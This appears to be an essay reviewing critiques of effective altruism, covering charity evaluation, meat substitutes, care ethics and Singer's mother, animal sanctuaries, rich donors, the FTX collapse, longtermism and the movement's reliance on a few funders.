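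Anthony Kalulu is a Ugandan farmer who has spent most of his life in extreme poverty. Truthdig reports that he wants to build a plant to process local crops, so that farmers have a reliable way to sell them. The article's writer is a friend of Kalulu's and has donated to his project. In 2021 Kalulu asked about a hundred effective altruists to post about his work on social media. One agreed, and another asked why he thought his project was more effective than all the others. The question was fair, because being poor doesn't guarantee that someone's business plan will work, but Kalulu had no evaluator to help him answer it. A survey would not have done much for him, and neither would a cash grant, because no single family could build the plant with one.

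In animal advocacy, the closest equivalent is Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants programme, which accepts more uncertainty and so might help a project like Sanders's. The grants spread money more widely, but the evaluator still chooses the recipients, so communities don't control the money.

Crary doubts that changes of this kind go far enough. She acknowledges that Animal Charity Evaluators now considers diversity in its own staffing and at the charities it assesses, but says such measures leave the framework untouched. She argues that the framework excludes views, found in feminist, anti-colonial and critical race theory, that people can only understand society from a particular standpoint. In her view, effective altruists could make room for people who hold those views only by giving up their own principles, which she says would be "finally a step towards doing a bit of good".

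Her reply works against anyone who thinks better recruitment would answer her philosophical objection, but less well against the moderate version of standpoint epistemology. If a new colleague says that nobody on her street can afford the burger, an evaluator can use that information without changing any principle.

### Meat substitutes as a test

In two other chapters, Elan Abrell and Michele Simon criticise meat substitutes on different grounds. Abrell, an anthropologist at Wesleyan University, writes about cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells. Simon writes about "alternative proteins", a term that also covers plant-based meat and dairy. According to Weltman's brief summary, both doubt that these products are a good bet, and both criticise cooperation with meat companies, and the Good Food Institute in particular.

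Simon's title calls alternative proteins a "private solution to a public problem". *"Eat up. Save Earth." Alternative proteins and the myth of inevitable sustainability* (2025) makes a similar objection, based on marketing materials, sustainability reports and interviews. It finds that the industry presents environmental damage as one technical problem, inefficient livestock, and treats every increase in sales as a guaranteed gain for the planet.

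In *Sanctuary to table dining*, Dutkiewicz and Abrell accept that widespread adoption of cultured meat would mean fewer animals killed for food, although producers will need living animals as a source of cells for the foreseeable future. But Abrell doubts whether cultured meat will be widely adopted.

So far it hasn't. Tavan, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the sustainability promise of cultured meat*, count more than 170 companies and over $3 billion of investment since 2019. Regulators in Singapore, the United States and Israel have approved a few products. But McGraw Center's *The Revolution That Died on Its Way to Dinner*, based on interviews with almost 60 investors and insiders, describes broken promises and unproven science, and concludes that a wider revolution was never realistic. Plant-based meat has also stalled. *Review of MEAT by Bruce Friedrich* discusses a recent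 book by the Good Food Institute's founder. Even the reviewer, a vegan who strongly supports these products, says that years of exponential growth in plant-based sales and cultured-meat investment have given way to uncertainty.

The slump supports the critics' view that meat substitutes were a riskier bet than their promoters admitted. It doesn't show that Sanders and de Lima have the right explanation, since shoppers with money and a good supermarket nearby may simply dislike the taste. Nor does it show that classes and festivals would have done better. Friedrich says effective altruists gave up trying to change people's diets about a decade ago because nothing had reduced meat consumption. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and failed attempts to persuade strangers may be weak evidence about months of cooking classes with neighbours. But Sanders's supporters would need results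 from such classes to show that Friedrich is wrong.

Sanders and de Lima also describe today's prices, whereas the Good Food Institute is betting that prices will fall. Living in a food desert doesn't help anyone predict the cost of producing cultured meat. Funders need engineers and forecasters for that, and their findings have mostly favoured the critics. Several studies between 2020 and 2022 were pessimistic about large-scale production. The research group Rethink Priorities then asked a panel of forecasters and experts, who thought cultured meat had a low chance of reaching significant volumes.

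According to The Unjournal's *Rethinking the Future of Cultured Meat*, these forecasts influenced effective altruists and may have reduced their support for cultured meat. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, is now re-examining the question because of more promising reports, some from people who may have a financial interest. If the forecasts did reduce support, outside evidence moved effective altruists towards Abrell's view. The strong version of standpoint epistemology would have given them less reason to look for that evidence.

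The charge that it offers a private solution only partly fits the Good Food Institute. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Does Alternative Meat Need Philanthropy to Take It Beyond*, Friedrich said that leaving the work to "the tender mercies of the private sector" would produce few products, slowly. Giving Green's *Good Food Institute* credits the group with unlocking millions of dollars of public research money and rates it highly cost-effective, though with low confidence in the estimate. In AgFunderNews' *There's no elephant in the alt protein room*, the institute's chief executive, Nigel Sizer, says public funding has reached a record but is still "nowhere near the level needed".

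Public research money can still support private products that poor people can't buy. Even if a plant burger became cheaper than beef, someone would have to get it into shops that people without cars can reach, and persuade them to try it. A funder planning that work would benefit from asking Sanders first.

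## Animal sanctuaries and Peter Singer's mother: whose outlook do the numbers express?

Consulting people like Sanders could correct the numbers in an evaluator's estimate. In the book's ninth chapter, Adams objects to the kind of person a donor has to become to follow such estimates. She writes from the ethics of care, a feminist approach that starts from particular relationships, dependence and attention to individuals. One of her examples is Peter Singer.

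Singer argued in 1972 that we have the same duty to help a suffering stranger on the other side of the world as to save a child drowning in a pond beside us. In 1999, an interviewer for The New Yorker asked how he could reconcile his ethics with paying for the care of his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. Singer conceded that this was "probably not the best use you could make of my money".

As Pettigrew reports the chapter, Adams thinks Singer acted rightly and then misunderstood what he had done. His mother had cared for him and their lives were closely connected, which gave him an obligation that has no place in effective altruism. He could have said that he cared about her and had "a responsibility to help her as she suffers this disabling illness" (p. 138). Instead, Adams says, he tried to take the view from nowhere. That ideal resembles "rational economic man", the detached individual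 of economic theory who compares costs and returns. Crary makes a similar connection in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, where she says the movement distracts people from how this image of human beings helps perpetuate suffering.

### What the money could have done

Pettigrew isn't sure that Singer's regret was a failure. His grandmother spent her last ten years suffering in a nursing home, and he says he feels very immediately what better care is worth. But care in Britain costs about £800 a week on average, or £208,000 over five years. He rounds this to £200,000 and says effective altruists expect that sum to prevent the deaths of fifty children, or one for every £4,000. He concludes that Singer was perhaps entitled to spend the money on his mother, but that such figures understandably gave him pause.

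The editors say in their introduction that effective altruism demands impartiality and so forbids people to favour their own families. Pettigrew denies that it demands impartiality. He argues that a large benefit to strangers can outweigh a small one to one's family, even when strangers count for much less. He therefore also disagrees with Berkey, who lists equal concern for everyone's interests among the movement's core commitments.

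Suppose, with invented numbers, that better care raises the mother's quality of life by 0.3 for five years, a gain of 1.5 QALYs. The fifty children each gain 50 healthy years, a total of 2,500 QALYs. If her son counts her health 1,000 times as heavily as a stranger's, her weighted gain is 1,500, still less than the children's 2,500. He would have to count it nearly 1,700 times as heavily for her gain to exceed theirs.

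Adams could answer that a responsibility is more than a consideration that counts for a lot. A son who would stop paying for his mother's care if malaria nets became cheap enough has hardly accepted responsibility for her. Pettigrew sees the force of this. Following the philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh's reading of Bernard Williams, he says that a utilitarian can never commit unconditionally to a person or a principle. He wouldn't think less of his relationship with his family if they would save fifty lives rather than help him, as long as they rarely had to choose. But rich people today face that choice all the time, and he accepts that this may count against utilitarianism.

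He thinks inequality is a problem for the ethics of care too. If there were little inequality, people could concentrate on those close to them and few would go without. But wealthy people are mostly close to other wealthy people, so when they look after their own circle, the money stays inside it.

Adams could reply that an ethics that starts from dependence need not stop at family and friends. Crary, drawing on eco-feminists and theorists of care, argues that the wealth of the global North depends on treating nature, women's reproductive labour and the care work of marginalised people as "free resources". If she is right, wealthy people already have ties to many workers they will never meet. They could honour those ties by supporting higher wages or taxes while still paying for a parent's care. This answers the point about inequality, but doesn't settle how Singer should spend a particular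 £200,000.

Some contributors also think the method dulls people's feelings. pattrice jones writes that it encourages "a kind of calculating dispassion that can lead to callousness" (p. 118). Pettigrew, by contrast, says the effective altruists he knows react viscerally to suffering, whoever suffers, and try to take "the view from everywhere". He thinks they often meet the usual standards of care ethics, which ask people to deliberate with sympathy, attend to concrete particulars and act to meet others' interests.

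The demand to attend to particulars is the hardest for an evaluator to meet. Nobody who pays for malaria nets can know which fifty children would have died without them. Those children are just as real, but a donor can't attend to them as Singer could attend to his mother. Broi argues in *Effective Altruism and Care Ethics* that the two approaches are largely compatible and may even converge. Liu (2025) offers a preliminary proposal for integrating them in *Beyond efficiency*. An effective altruist and a care ethicist could agree about most charitable giving and still disagree about whether Singer had anything to regret.

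### Esther, Fred and the hens

Three chapters by advocates of animal sanctuaries make a similar case for individual animals. Krista Hiddema defends spending the $600,000 needed to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a pig who had become a companion animal. Rachel McCrystal says she would have taken in a goat named Fred "in a second" (p. 201), though his care at her sanctuary would have cost tens of thousands of dollars over his life.

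By Animal Charity Evaluators' estimate, cage-free work helps roughly 11 hens per dollar, so $600,000 would help about 6.6 million. Even if that estimate were 100 times too high, the money would still help 66,000. An evaluator would also have to ask whether any of the $600,000 bought equipment that vets could use for other animals.

In Oxford Public Philosophy's *A Review of ‘The Good it Promises, The Harm It Does’*, Wyatt Radzin finds the sanctuary chapters especially compelling because they describe animals the way one would describe people, with friends, preferences and goals. She thinks many readers are tempted to be utilitarians about animals while holding that each human is an end in themselves. She argues that if animals lead rich individual lives, adding up their welfare looks as objectionable as adding up ours.

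But each hen is also an individual and more than a number, even though nobody has named her, so respect for individuals doesn't explain why Esther should come first. A better explanation is that particular people had taken Esther in and she depended on them, which is the kind of reason Adams gives in the case of Singer's mother. This reason is weaker for Fred, who didn't yet live at the sanctuary. It also gives a distant foundation much less reason to pay than it gives people who live with a pig.

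Chappell responds to a passage where a sanctuary supporter asks whether it is "truly okay to ignore the mind-numbing suffering of those we could save" for the sake of indirect gains (p. 196). He calls this a full-throated endorsement of identifiable victim bias, the tendency to do more for one known victim than for many unknown ones. He says that anyone who passes up the indirect gains ignores the suffering of even more victims. His reply works if the sanctuary's aim is to reduce suffering as much as possible. It works less well against someone who has promised a home to a particular animal, since keeping that promise isn't a mistake about numbers.

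Funders will support sanctuaries if, for example, visitors go home and give to more effective animal charities. The editors object that this reduces care and empathy to "mere means to other ends" and makes important parts of carers' lives invisible (pp. xxviii–xxix). Chappell answers sarcastically that the editors seem to think animal charities exist to make their employees feel seen. Chappell's reply is unfair, because the animals at a sanctuary benefit from the care. But the editors also infer too quickly what funders value from what they will pay for. A person can admire a neighbour's devotion to a sick parent without thinking a charity should fund it.

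### Why rich donors like the method

Crary extends the argument from personal relationships to the economy. She says effective altruists never ask how their audience came to have so much spare money. She argues that their language of efficiency suits the institutions that made these people rich, as does "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in business or finance to donate more. Singer has called Bill Gates and Warren Buffett "the greatest effective altruists in human history". Crary thinks the movement owes its success largely to this fit rather than to the quality of its moral theory.

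She calls this "a textbook case of moral corruption" because the movement benefits from fortunes made in an economy that it doesn't criticise. She is accusing the movement as a whole, and she accepts that many of its members are sincere.

A careful donor could overlook the harm behind a salary. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees destroys 200,000 QALYs a year and could easily replace any employee. Each can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway, and so subtracts nothing from the good their donations do. The harm is then missing from all 1,000 calculations. An evaluator could instead assign each employee an equal share, 200 QALYs a year, but would first have to decide how responsibility for a shared harm works.

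Crary (2026) said in an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, that money or worldly appeal "doesn't reliably indicate good ideas". Still, a method's appeal to rich people doesn't show that it gives wrong answers either. Crary's explanation assumes that the movement's theory is weak, which she has to establish separately through her three critiques.

Her explanation is more useful as a guide to where mistakes are likely. If donors' outlook shapes the numbers, its influence should be visible in the value judgements and in the subjects that evaluators don't examine. There is some evidence of the first, since GiveWell gave the people it surveyed in Ghana and Kenya less say over its values than it gave its own donors. The evidence on the second is mixed. Coefficient Giving lists its early grants to the campaign for more housing among its successes, and that campaign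 has won new laws in New York and California. Its staff are clearly willing to fund political change, though this change poses little threat to large fortunes.

Singer defended his view of billionaires in a 2021 interview that Crary cites. He said it was only realistic to expect that there would still be billionaires, and that it was "much better" to have ones who give most of their money away thoughtfully and effectively. He is right if the alternative is billionaires who keep it. But Singer's comparison takes for granted the system that produces such fortunes, which Crary wants people to question. Knowing whether generous billionaires make governments less willing to tax great wealth would help decide between them.

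### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of the movement's biggest funders, declared bankruptcy. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been earning to give. According to an account quoted in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), when Bankman-Fried was a student, he told MacAskill that he wanted to devote his career to animal welfare, and MacAskill convinced him that he could do more good by making a lot of money and donating it.

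The following month, in *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism*, Gruen and her co-editors wrote that "catastrophic financial hustles" in cryptocurrency had started to expose the movement's dangers. They also criticised its influence on young people who try to earn as much as they can and give most of it away.

"Predictably" is rather strong, because Crary had not predicted a fraud. She had attacked earning to give the year before, but her objection applied to legal careers. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow to the main event" because she thinks the movement would be just as corrupt if every donor obeyed the law.

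The case does support a narrower worry that people who depend on a donor have an incentive not to examine the donor's conduct too closely. Crary cites reporting that effective altruists were debating Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018. FTX's charitable fund later committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised.

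MacAskill responded to FTX's collapse by rejecting the idea that the ends justify the means. Common Dreams' *Has FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism* (2022) reports that the fund had distributed $132 million by June 2022, less than 1 per cent of the wealth Bankman-Fried was then believed to have. This makes generosity a less convincing explanation for what Bankman-Fried did, although he may have planned to give much more later.

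MacAskill's rule doesn't follow from the expected-value formula alone, because under that formula a large enough possible benefit could outweigh customers' losses. Effective altruists who want a firm ban on such gambles need a separate principle, or good evidence that people who break the rule usually end up doing harm.

### Donors and the far future

In their coda on longtermism, the editors extend the criticism to future generations. Chappell says the coda is merely sneering, but Crary argues the point more fully in her 2023 article. If a trillion people might live in the future, a grant that reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million has an expected value of a million lives. That is far more than Pettigrew's fifty children, yet nobody can test whether the true reduction is one in a million or zero. Crary thinks such reasoning makes present suffering look unimportant and flatters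 donors, who can see themselves as saving the world when they might otherwise ask whether they were complicit in its injustices. But Singer, also a utilitarian, doubts that preventing extinction should have this priority. The calculation needn't lead to the conclusions rich donors want, though they have a lot of freedom to choose a guess that suits them.

In her 2026 talk, Crary says longtermism helps the leaders of AI companies present their businesses as philanthropy while playing down the harm they do now. She points out that technology billionaires fund several of the institutes that study these questions. However, one of the people she discusses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants the United States to halt AI research, which would be against the companies' interests. She recommends measures to keep private money from distorting journalism, politics and education.

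### Who gives and who belongs

Crary is right that the movement depends on a few very rich donors. In 2025, roughly four-fifths of the money Coefficient Giving directed came from Good Ventures, the foundation of one couple, even though the amount from other donors more than doubled that year, to over $200 million.

Jack Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, describes how this affects charities. By most estimates, Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of work against factory farming, and in many fields no other funder could replace it if it withdrew. Lewars says he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" A donor's outlook can therefore shape a charity's plans before any evaluator scores them. Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he advises major donors and runs his own fund.

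Global health depends less on one donor, since GiveWell seems to raise about $300 million a year from other donors, according to *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*. But *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* warns that this year's grant leaves the movement's two largest funders exposed to "the same volatile source".

Effective altruism's members are a different group from its big donors. In the movement's own 2024 survey, which 2,078 people answered, 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white and the average age was 32. Nearly 30 per cent had attended one of the world's top 25 universities. Fifteen per cent said their main career strategy was earning to give, up from 10 per cent in 2022. The published results don't include incomes, and the organisers can't tell how well the respondents represent the whole movement.

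Seventy per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and 4.5 per cent on the right or centre-right. Admiration for the rich therefore probably doesn't explain why so few effective altruists attack capitalism. They may need the money, as Crary's account would suggest, or doubt that another system would be better, as Pettigrew suspects.

Lewars wants more large funders, perhaps including a foundation for each of Anthropic's co-founders. He also suggests hiring some of the about 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. These changes would protect charities from one funder's mistakes and might bring in people with different views. They would do less to answer Crary's critique, because technology founders would still decide where the money went.
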